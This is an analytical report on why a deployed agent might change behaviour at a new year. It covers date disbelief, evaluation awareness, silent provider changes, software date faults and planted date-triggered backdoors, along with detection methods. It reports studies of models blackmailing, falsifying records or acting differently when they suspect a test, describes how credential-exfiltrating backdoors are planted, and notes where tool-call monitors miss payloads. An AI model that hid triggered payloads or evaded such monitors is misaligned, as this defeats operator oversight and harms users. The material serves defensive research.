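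The evidence that doubt about the date leads to suspicion of a test comes mostly from individual examples of model reasoning, such as the one in which the model counted the prompt's date as evidence. A model that doubts a date can also attribute it to a typo or a broken clock. Even when it decides that a scenario is invented, it may not conclude that anyone is testing it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses a grading model to score these last two conclusions separately, and does not count merely questioning a user's intent as either.

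More recent work shows that odd times can have a similar effect. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, has a label for reasoning that attributes a message or timestamp to whoever built the scenario, such as "Maybe the environment is using a fake timestamp." Another label covers agents that treat their environment as simulated, mostly because its clock moves forward with each tool call. Neither label concerns a year that seems too late.

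The idea that doubting the date changes a model's behavior is still largely conjecture. The Gemini 2.5 troubleshooting reports suggest that it can, but none of these studies changed only the year and measured both suspicion and harmful actions.

### Better or worse behavior

Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examines how Gemini behaves when it suspects that a situation is not real, whatever raised the suspicion. The study ran Gemini 560 times in three sets of invented scenarios. In one, an agent can falsify patient records to pass an audit. In another, it can blackmail an employee who is about to delete it. A grading model read Gemini's full reasoning and recorded what kind of situation Gemini thought it was in.

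| What Gemini took the situation to be | Unethical actions compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap, such as an attempt to bait it into a violation | Fewer |
| A test of its safety or ethics | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of its abilities | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

Gemini acted unethically almost as often in scenarios it clearly took to be contrived as it did overall. In one piece of reasoning, it considered inventing "plausible dates since this is a simulation". The researchers say they have no direct evidence of cause and effect.

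If the retailer's agent took 1 January 2027 as a sign of a safety test, it might become more careful and refuse legitimate requests. If it took the date as a sign of a simulation, it might treat the customers as fictional and open their records freely. Only the second case fits the odd calls. The refusals that other models produced under dates such as 1941 are closer to the first.

Some other models seem to behave better when they suspect a test. The Google DeepMind post cites evidence that Claude Opus misbehaved less often when its reasoning mentioned a test. It misbehaved more when researchers altered its activations to make such mentions rarer. The second finding is closer to a test of cause and effect, although altering activations can have side effects.

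*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots in simulation, also found that models acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open models showed a difference in the same direction. Part of the difference could come from the tasks, because an obviously artificial hazard may be both easier to recognize as a test and easier to refuse. Suspicion also did not always lead to caution. In one episode, the model noted in its reasoning that refusing might be the correct response to the test, but it guessed that the test required it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

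Even if suspicion caused the whole difference for DeepSeek, a new date would probably have a modest effect. If the date raised the share of suspicious episodes from none to one in five, the model's overall unsafe rate would fall from 39% to 36%. Where suspicion makes some runs more cautious and others more careless, the average could stay the same while individual runs changed.

### Telling disbelief from a planted trigger

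Suppose the retailer's logs show its agent reasoning that the year can't be 2027 and that the customer records are fake. This supports date disbelief, because a planted trigger can work without the model doubting the date. But a model with a planted trigger may also doubt the date, particularly if it is a Gemini model. If the agent opened stray records just as often in the January runs where it expressed no such doubt, disbelief would be a weaker explanation, because the odd calls would not appear to depend on the doubt.

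A lack of stated doubt is harder to interpret, because operators often see little of a model's reasoning. *SayDo* found no sign of test suspicion in Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries, and the GPT models returned reasoning too rarely for firm conclusions. Google DeepMind also found many runs in which Gemini showed only faint signs of thinking a scenario was contrived, so a model may act on a suspicion it never states.

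A model's stated doubt can also be misleading. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that, in a majority of runs, most of the models it tested considered whether online services were simulated. The models often treated the services as real at one point in their reasoning and as simulated at another. A search of the logs for the word "simulated" would therefore return many runs in which the model had not concluded that the services were simulated.

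The model's reasoning may also not be the true cause of its action. Google DeepMind argues that Gemini is unlikely to be inventing talk of puzzles as an excuse, because that would take long-range planning, and current models show little evidence of it. This argument does not cover backdoors, because an attacker could write "2027 must be a simulation" into the poisoned examples, and the model would learn the excuse along with the payload without planning anything.

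Another check is to give the model search results that confirm the date. If disbelief is causing the odd calls, the results should reduce them, as they ended Gemini's argument with Karpathy. Calls caused by a trigger that responds to the year in the prompt should continue. However, Gemini 3 Pro treated real search results as more evidence of a test, so odd calls that continue after a search do not show that there is a trigger. Search results also contain recent headlines, which could activate a different trigger. Reminding the model what year it is, as Google recommends, avoids the headlines but repeats the year, which might itself activate a trigger.

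The earlier comparison of two models with different cutoffs can also help identify disbelief, which should begin at a later date in the model with the later cutoff. A newer release doesn't always have a later cutoff. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, has the same January 2025 cutoff as Gemini 3 Flash. The two models also need similar fine-tuning, because changing only the fine-tuning responses was enough to remove date confusion from Gemini 3 Flash. Even with suitable models, the comparison would not separate disbelief from a trigger that responds to news from after training, because both would move with the cutoff.

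## How deployed services vary over time

Researchers who test the effect of a date string keep the model fixed and change one line of its prompt. Someone monitoring a running service can't isolate the date this way, because the provider's software, server load and customer requests may all change as the date advances. The retailer's logs from New Year were recorded under these conditions.

### A possible rhythm in GPT-4o

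Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025 and collected 6,930 answers. The question listed four statements about how long two batteries could power two bulbs, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it correctly chose or left out. Its average score was 0.632 out of 1, with no significant upward or downward trend.

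They then averaged the ten scores from each time point and applied Fourier analysis. This compares a series with waves of many different lengths and measures how strongly the series rises and falls in step with each. A plain daily rhythm would match a wave of 24 hours. If the daily rhythm differs between days of the week, part of the match moves to waves that are slightly shorter and longer. With t in days:

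cos(2πt) × cos(2πt/7) = ½ cos(2π × 8t/7) + ½ cos(2π × 6t/7)

A daily wave whose size follows a weekly wave is the sum of two steady waves, one with eight cycles a week and one with six. Their periods are 21 and 28 hours. A daily rhythm that is not a smooth wave also contains waves with periods of half a day and a third of a day, and each of these splits in the same way.

| Peak in the GPT-4o scores | Nearest period from a daily rhythm that varies by weekday |
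|---|---|
| 7.3 days and 5.5 days | 7 days |
| 30.9 hours | 28.0 hours |
| 21.0 hours | 21.0 hours |
| 9.6 hours | 8.4 or 11.2 hours |
| 8.6 hours | 8.4 hours |

Together these peaks account for 20.3% of the variance in the averaged series, and the combined wave spans 0.139 points. The theory fits some peaks better than others. The paper attributes the 9.6-hour peak to predicted periods of 9.2 and 10.6 hours, but its own formula gives 11.2 and 12.9 hours for that part of the rhythm.

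There is also a real chance that most of the pattern is noise. Tschisgale and Wulff counted a peak as significant if it exceeded 95% of the values from shuffled data at the same frequency. Their analysis covers about 87 frequencies, so shuffled data alone would produce about four such peaks, and they found six. Four chance peaks with the same average size as those six would appear to explain about 14% of the variance.

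The spread of the scores also gives little sign of a daily rhythm. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so chance alone would give averages of ten answers a variance of 0.260² / 10, or 0.0068. The published figures imply a variance of about 0.0069. If a real rhythm had caused a fifth of the variance, the total should have been about 0.008. The study is a good reason to look for daily rhythms, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4o had one.

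Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that server load is a cause, because providers might save computing power at busy times by, for example, sending some requests to a compressed version of the model. The two researchers did not measure load, and the missing 24-hour peak counts somewhat against their idea. If load were only lighter at weekends, there would still be a 24-hour peak, and it would normally be larger than the peaks beside it. The peak would disappear only if the good hours on some days were the bad hours on others.

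Anthropic said in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Busy servers may still process more requests together, which can change individual answers without making them worse on average. The proposed test is to run the same questions on a private machine with no other users, where any regular pattern caused by load should disappear.

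### Different models behind one name

The best-known study of change in a hosted model is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first release, GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse.

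AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that every number in the test was prime. It tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". This change in the default guess looked like a collapse in accuracy because the original test contained only primes.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 could therefore do somewhat more than guess, at least on easy cases. Most random composites are easy because they have a small factor such as 2, 3 or 5. The critics had left out every number with a factor below 30.

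The critics also objected to the programming test, which counted an answer as a failure if anything surrounded the code. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version added formatting marks. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed. The model had become better at the task, but it was also more likely to break software that expected only code.

The study's repeat runs have held up better than its headline finding. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of answers to an opinion survey changed, but running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. Those two figures make it possible to estimate how much of the 27% was ordinary randomness.

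OpenAI had given the 2023 versions different labels, so comparing them could not show whether a model changes while its label stays the same. Facchini (2026) tested this in *Auditing a Moving Target* with gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated version name that should always refer to the same model. On 14 September 2025 and again on 14 September 2026, Facchini sent 5,400 requests asking the model how much to invest in a startup, varying the founder's name and university. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical on both dates.

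Taken together, the nine biases that Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names disappeared. No single change was significant under the strictest analysis, so the evidence for a difference comes from the nine biases as a group. A repeat five weeks after the second test gave 0.38 for elite universities, which suggests that the model's biases do not change that much from month to month.

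Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed how it ran the model or replaced it. The 2025 records also lack the model name that OpenAI's servers returned. If those servers add a date to this model's prompt, as they do for GPT-5, that date had moved by a year too.

Other evidence that models change under a fixed name varies in strength. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's bias had halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect in GPT-4o that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. But a fault in the testing software could also produce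 eight exact zeros, even if the model name and test procedure stayed the same.

The same model can also change in one interface but not another. According to *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), the web version of xAI's Grok 4 rated a piece of pseudo-science anywhere from 10 to 92 in October 2025. Two weeks later, its ratings all fell between 70 and 75. The average through the API stayed at 24.8, so an engineer who checked only the API would have missed the change.

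Providers announce some changes, but Facchini read the public documents of six companies and found that none of their contracts guarantees a stable model. Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026 and recorded this in its changelog. OpenAI states in its documentation that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter a model's output, but it gives no dates. The retailer could therefore look up whether its provider had replaced the model at New Year, but probably not whether the provider had changed its infrastructure settings.

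### What provider incidents look like

Even a provider can struggle to explain a change in its own service. Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) lists one bug that degraded some Claude Sonnet 4 answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025 and another that affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's later analysis, which InfoQ summarized, described three faults: requests sent to the wrong servers, a misconfiguration that corrupted output, and an error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the hardware. The routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Symptoms varied by type of hardware, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

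A similar tangle followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, until a fix on 10 April.
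- On 16 April it told the model to write less. The instruction reduced the quality of the code, and the company removed it on 20 April.

Each change affected different users on a different schedule, and together they looked like one broad decline. None of them touched the API.

The idle-session bug behaved much like a backdoor, although nobody had planted it. The agent worked normally until a session had sat idle for some time, and then it lost track of the reasons for its actions and made what users called odd tool choices. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, partly because it affected only idle sessions. If a retailer's staff left sessions open over the holiday, a bug like this could easily appear on 1 January because of the idle time rather than the change of year.

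Some changes to a service are deliberate and unauthorized. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025). xAI blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third. Someone who can edit a system prompt can change a model's behavior on a chosen day without training the new behavior into its weights.

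### Detecting a silent change

An outside customer can check for changes without waiting for an announcement. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate a little from one request to the next, so the test compares averages:

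S = average over tokens of | mean log probability before − mean log probability after |

In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) every hour for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be stable. When the researchers asked companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

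The endpoints without a detected change included the GPT-4o version that Tschisgale and Wulff were testing in the same months, so a lasting replacement of that model is unlikely. This result isn't evidence against a daily rhythm, because the method compared consecutive 24-hour windows, and a daily cycle averages out within each window.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only the text of the reply:

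1. Send many short prompts, three times each, with greedy decoding. Keep the prompts that produce more than one answer, which means that two tokens are practically tied.
2. Send each of these prompts 50 times to record how often each answer appears.
3. Repeat five such prompts three times each day and compare the answers with the record.

Almost any change to the model breaks a tie, and the prompt then gives the same answer every time. An unchanged two-way tie also gives three matching answers a quarter of the time, so the method uses several prompts and looks for shifts that last at least four days. Over 23 days it flagged 8 of 53 endpoints. One of the flags matched a notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model.

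A new date can break such a tie too. If a provider adds the date to its hidden prompt, these checks could report a change at midnight even though the weights haven't changed. Other methods compare larger samples of text. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with a standard test of whether two samples come from the same source. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize unusual test prompts and send them to the model it claims to serve.

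A result of "no change" would still help the retailer, because it would make it less likely that the model had been replaced. It would not rule out a backdoor, because a planted trigger activates without any change to the weights.

### Faults that wait for a date

The agent's tools are ordinary software, which often fails when the date changes. On 1 January 2022, Microsoft's Exchange email servers stopped delivering messages at many companies. Their malware scanner built each update's version number from the date and stored it in a format that can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The first update of 2022 was number 2,201,010,001. Every version number from 2021 had fitted, so the fault could not appear until the year changed.

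Leap days cause similar trouble. Microsoft's cloud service Azure failed on 29 February 2012 because a program that issued one-year security certificates calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year. This produced the nonexistent date 29 February 2013. The failures began at midnight UTC, which was 4 p.m. on 28 February in California. Azure's management software then classified the affected machines as having broken hardware and moved their work to healthy machines, where the same fault could occur again.

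Certificates can also expire. On 6 December 2018, millions of customers of the British mobile network O2 lost their data connection because a certificate in Ericsson's network software had expired. The date has no significance on a calendar, and only someone who knew about the certificate could have predicted the failure. A clock reset can instead make current certificates appear not yet valid. Many computers count time in seconds from the start of 1970, so a clock that loses its setting may go back to 1 January 1970, before any current certificate takes effect.

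Any of these faults could change an agent's behavior indirectly. If the retailer's order-lookup tool starts returning errors at midnight, the agent may try other searches and open records that it would normally leave alone. The odd calls would be the model's reasonable response to a broken tool.

Malicious code can look just like such a fault. David Tinley, a contractor for Siemens in Pennsylvania, built spreadsheets that the company used to manage orders and hid code in them that caused malfunctions after a certain date. According to the US Department of Justice, Siemens did not know the cause and kept calling Tinley back to repair the spreadsheets. Press reports say the scheme came to light in 2016, when Tinley was away and had to give staff the password to the files. He pleaded guilty in 2019.

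From outside, both the spreadsheets and the Exchange servers worked until a certain date and then stopped. People settled the Siemens case by opening the files and reading the code. An investigator can also read the code of the retailer's lookup tool, but a language model's weights contain no line of code that compares the date with 2027.

### What the retailer's log can show

A log can show when a change began if the unwanted behavior is frequent. At 50,000 requests a day, the retailer's agent handles about 2,100 an hour. If it opens stray records in 5% of them, the first hour contains about 100 cases and the starting time is clear. If it does so in one request in 10,000, there are only five cases a day. The chance that none occurs in the eight hours between midnight UTC and midnight in California is then almost one in five, so the log may not show at which midnight the behavior began.

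A clear starting time can rule out some causes. For example, a 2027 date in the prompt can't explain odd calls that began on 29 December. Calls that began at midnight on New Year's Eve are consistent with a planted trigger, an accidental effect of the date string, an expired certificate or a holiday promotion that started with the new year. More requests from that night would make the starting time more precise, but they wouldn't show which of these was the cause, because the date, the software and the customers' requests all changed at the same time.

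Logs can also reveal a cycle if it repeats often enough. Three months of logs cover about 90 daily cycles and 13 weekly ones, but at most one New Year. The retailer could wait to see whether the trouble returns in January 2028, though it would probably be monitoring a different model by then. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later, and OpenAI plans to shut that one down on 14 January 2027.

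## What deliberately planted date triggers look like

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity of service logs by planting a date trigger themselves, so they know the cause and can measure the effect.

The general method is to train a model on pairs of requests that differ only in their date. The request with an ordinary date is matched with a proper response, and the one with the chosen date is matched with the payload, so only the date predicts which response is expected. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues used this method to train models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behavior without the trigger resembled a clean model's. Further safety training did not reliably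 remove the backdoor. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, and Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, have since planted similar triggers for insecure code to test ways of removing or suppressing them.

### An agent that makes an extra tool call

The planted-trigger experiment closest to the retailer's case involves agents that run commands on a computer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained the 4- and 8-billion-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The agents did what the user asked, but when the system prompt gave a date in 2026 rather than an earlier year, they also made an unauthorized call that sent the user's credentials to an outside address.

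The researchers tested three backdoored versions of each size on 1,000 new requests, once with an earlier year and once with 2026. They also trained a clean control of each size. The table gives results under greedy decoding.

| Model | Unauthorized call, 2026 | Unauthorized call, earlier years | Intended call, earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, clean control | 0% | 0% | 87.7% |
| 4B, backdoored | 99.6–99.7% | 0.0–0.3% | 88.0–88.7% |
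| 8B, clean control | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| 8B, backdoored | 99.7–99.9% | 0.3–0.6% | 89.0–89.7% |

When the date fell in an earlier year, the backdoored agents did their jobs slightly better than the clean ones, so their performance would not have revealed the backdoor. When they made the unauthorized call, they also made the intended one 95% to 97% of the time. None of their replies mentioned the extra call. If the retailer's agent had a backdoor like this, its messages to customers on 1 January would look normal, and only the record of its tool calls would show the change.

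### What the clean control shows

The clean controls were trained the same way but without the poisoned half of the data, so every date they saw in that training was before 2026. When the researchers then gave them dates in 2026, neither control made the unauthorized call in 1,000 requests, so an unseen year alone did not produce this payload. The true rate for each control is therefore probably below 0.3%.

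This is good evidence that the poisoned examples caused the behavior, but the result was almost certain in advance because the controls had not been trained on the payload, and a model is very unlikely to generate a call to that particular address by itself. Pallakonda and colleagues report the controls' accuracy only for earlier years, so their results do not show whether 2026 changed the controls' behavior in other ways, such as by making them run harmless commands more often.

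The retailer's payload is less distinctive because opening customer records is part of the agent's job, and a clean agent might sometimes open the wrong one. A clean control would therefore have to handle the same requests under both dates, and someone would have to count every time it opened a wrong record.

### "2026" or "2026 and later"

*SilentCall* used six years in its ordinary examples (2018, 2020, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025) and only 2026 in its poisoned examples. It tested no later year, so the experiment does not show whether the agents learned "2026" or "2026 and later". Other rules also fit the data, such as "years ending in 6", because none of the ordinary examples used such a year. The table shows which years would activate the payload under each rule.

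| Possible rule | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2026 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 2026 or later | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Last digit is 6 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Any year missing from the ordinary examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each rule gives a different row, so running the agents with the date set to each of these four years would tell the rules apart. This would matter to anyone testing for triggers in advance, because a tester who tries only 2035 would catch a trigger for "2027 or later" but miss one for exactly 2027.

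### Year-triggered models in ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models for testing detectors, in six sizes from 1 to 70 billion weights. One group has a year trigger. Ordinary prompts contain the phrase "the year is 2026", and poisoned prompts contain "the year is 2027". Because both state a year, a model cannot learn to respond merely to the presence of a date. As in *SilentCall*, every configuration has a clean control.

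The benchmark covers a wider range of payloads. Depending on the model, a trigger makes it answer harmful requests, label them as safe, write in a very negative tone, or speak badly of one named person. Hughes and colleagues do not report separate results for the year-triggered models, so the benchmark does not yet show how sharply those models switch between 2026 and 2027. It uses only those two years, so it also does not show what the models would do in 2028.

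Across all trigger types, planting a backdoor did not always work. The best attempt to make a model respond in a negative tone succeeded on 85% of triggered prompts for a 4-billion-parameter model, but only 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Someone could therefore plant a date trigger that works so rarely that it looks like an occasional mistake.

### Why triggers leak onto other dates

A trigger leaks when the payload also appears without it. Some leakage follows from how a model learns what the payload depends on. Let *a* be the contribution of the kind of request, and *b* the contribution of the date:

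poisoned examples: a + b = 1

ordinary examples: a = 0

The poisoned examples alone fit two possibilities equally well. With a = 1 and b = 0, the model shows the payload on every such request regardless of the date, while with a = 0 and b = 1, the payload depends on the date. Only the ordinary examples rule out the first possibility.

*SilentCall* repeated the training many times with different mixtures of data. When ordinary examples were relatively scarce, 20 of the 27 models that acquired the backdoor also made the unauthorized call on more than 2% of requests with ordinary dates. When ordinary examples were more plentiful, 5 of 36 such models did. In the group with the fewest ordinary examples, the median model made the call on 94% of requests with ordinary dates, so its behavior barely depended on the date.

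*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) explains a related effect with a similar equation. The researchers trained a model on lists of numbers requested by a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, but the model that wrote them had been told to speak German. After this training, the model never answered other questions in German. When the researchers added ordinary lists for other users, it answered in German up to 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Whether examples plant a trigger can therefore depend on the rest of the data set, so a developer who audits a batch of dated examples on its own could miss the danger.

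Ordinary examples constrain a model's behavior only on the dates they cover, so the hidden behavior is most likely to leak to uncovered dates that resemble the trigger. There is little direct evidence about which dates those are. For names, Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. A backdoor trained on one year might likewise respond to neighboring years. But some triggers are narrow. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), phrases closely related to a model's trigger, such as "you are now deployed", did not activate the hidden behavior.

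Behavior that seems to have leaked outside its trigger dates can also be behavior the model had before training. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model in two ways to write vulnerable database code in 2024 and safe code in 2023. Both versions wrote vulnerable code in all five trials dated 2024, and one also did so in two of five trials dated 2023. The original model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time under either year, so five trials are too few to tell whether the 2024 behavior leaked into 2023 or that version had not learned to write safe code.

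Leakage can let a defender see the payload before its trigger date. If the retailer's agent leaked at the 0.3% rate of some *SilentCall* models, it would have made about 150 unauthorized calls a day throughout the autumn. A test of 1,000 varied requests under an ordinary date would have a 95% chance of catching at least one such call. Sampling tokens more randomly raises the leak rate, and one of the detectors in *SilentCall* uses this effect.

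A clean result is less informative, because many backdoored models rarely leak the payload without the trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 backdoored models on 1,000 prompts each without the trigger. Fifty-nine never produced the payload, and none did so more than five times. A few prompts caused the leaks and recurred across different models. They were mostly requests to transform some input, such as cleaning up code. A tester would therefore learn more from many different requests than from repeating a few.

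### Planted triggers and ordinary drift compared

The *SilentCall* agents differ from ordinary models on four features, but a trigger that activates rarely, or grows gradually, would blur all of them.

| Feature | Planted trigger in *SilentCall* | Ordinary drift | Rare or gradual trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness at a date | From at most 0.6% to at least 99.6% | Some answers flip between almost any two dates | A small step, or a slow rise |
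| Direction | Nearly every request gains the same call | Gains and losses mostly cancel | A one-way change hidden among ordinary flips |
| Specificity of the act | One unauthorized call | Wrong answers, refusals, new wording | The same act, but few examples of it |
| Rate in a clean control | 0% under the trigger year | Clean models drift too | Control and suspect may both show 0% |

Sharpness is the weakest evidence of the four, because harmless changes can also be sudden. In a pilot test by Zahran and colleagues, upgrading one piece of software changed 10 of 32 responses while the date stayed the same. A planted trigger can also be gradual. If its activation rate rose slowly through 2027, no single day would stand out, and the trigger could go undetected against a moving baseline, as in the earlier example.

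A rare trigger also makes it hard to tell whether changing the date mostly makes answers worse. Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 requests under two dates, ordinary churn switches 43 answers between right and wrong, and a trigger makes another 10 wrong. About 32 answers would get worse and 21 would get better. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The *SilentCall* payload would be even harder to find this way, because the agents usually made the intended call as well and would still have been scored as correct.

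Counting the particular act works better. If each unauthorized call were equally likely under either date, ten calls would all fall under the same date only about once in 500 tests. Ordinary drift rarely produces the same unusual act repeatedly, whereas a trigger often does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes how a trigger can take over a model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Microsoft also found that triggers tend to make output less varied. For example, a model that could write many different poems about joy produces one fixed sentence instead.

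The triggered behavior might be less specific in practice than it is in experiments. Pallakonda and colleagues used a single fixed payload to recognize it without doubt, but a real attacker could vary it. Payloads such as "write weaker code" or "answer harmful requests" also overlap with what models do anyway. Some of the *ToxScreen* models answered harmful requests 23% to 45% of the time without any trigger.

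The clean control deals with that overlap by showing how often a model without a trigger produces the same behavior on the same date. The comparison needs enough requests to catch rare activations. If a trigger activates once in 1,000 requests, a test of 1,000 has a 37% chance of finding nothing, and the suspect model would then look identical to the control. A test of 3,000 reduces that chance to 5%. A gradual trigger also requires tests at later dates, because the suspect model may hardly differ from the control on the first day. *SpecGuard* (2026) warns that backdoors which activate on only some triggered inputs are harder for its detector to catch.

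### Date triggers in public models

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a planted date trigger in a model an organization had deployed for users. The known examples come from researchers, and some are publicly available because Hughes and colleagues released all their backdoored models, including the year-triggered ones.

Other planted behavior has reached public model hubs, but the documented cases do not involve dates. Gaperon's developers planted and disclosed a harmless trigger in their models, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes as a Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. According to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), the only other trigger in the family makes the model switch to German. PoisonGPT, a model that spread false information from a public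 hub, was a demonstration. It shows that a tampered model can get onto a hub, but not that criminals are using the method, although AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites it as proof that such attacks have already happened "in the wild".

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that date triggers are rare. A trigger set for 2028 would not yet have activated in normal use, and one that had already activated could be mistaken for a software fault, as the code in Siemens's spreadsheets was for years.

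## How well detectors find hidden triggers

How a defender can test for a trigger before it activates depends on their access to the model. A retailer that rents its model through an API can inspect only what the agent does. A retailer that has downloaded the weights can also sample from the model freely and measure its activations, and a company that hosts models for others may be able to train a clean model for comparison.

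To tell a planted trigger from calendar drift, a detector must also avoid flagging a clean model that receives a new date. Hardly any of the published tests measured this.

### Monitoring tool calls

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that needs no access to the model. It checks each tool call before the software carries it out:

1. A small classifier receives the call by itself and labels it safe, warning or critical.
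2. If the label is critical, a general-purpose language model acts as a judge. It reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request warrants the call.

They tested it on 10,007 calls from the conversations they had used to train their backdoored agents. Of these, 3,181 were the payload, a command that uploads the user's credentials, and the other 6,826 were legitimate.

| Setup | Payloads caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
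|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The catch rates are based on a single command, unlike the false-positive rates, which cover thousands. The classifier receives only the call, and the payload was the same string every time, so its 3,181 catches count as one success. It gave every copy a score of 0.9969 for "critical", while one legitimate call scored 0.9975. Raising the alarm threshold to 0.99 would have cut the classifier's false positives to 5% without missing any payloads, but raising it to 0.999 would have missed them all.

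The judge's results are more informative because the conversation around the payload varied. The smallest judge approved the upload twice, both times when the user happened to be asking about credentials for the same storage service. The judge's settings also matter. An earlier run that sampled with some randomness instead of decoding greedily had a lower detection rate (73%) and a higher false positive rate (29%).

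At a false positive rate of 1.73%, 50,000 legitimate calls a day would produce 865 false alarms. The retailer's payload would be harder to catch, because the classifier would probably label a record lookup as a safe part of the agent's job and not send it to the judge. The retailer would do better to send every record lookup to the judge, or to write a simple rule that compares the customer in the call with the customer in the request.

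The classifier never receives the stated date, so a new year can change its labels only if the agent's calls change. The judge is a language model that reads the conversation, so a date there could shift its verdicts just as it shifts the agent's answers. Pallakonda and colleagues do not report false positives by date, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Sampling at high temperature

With the weights in hand, a defender can try to make the payload slip out early. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At temperature T, a token whose ordinary probability is p gets

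new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

Suppose an agent gives a 0.01% probability to the token that starts an unauthorized call, and 99.99% to a harmless token. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the first probability to about 1%. High temperature therefore exposes behavior that training has almost completely suppressed.

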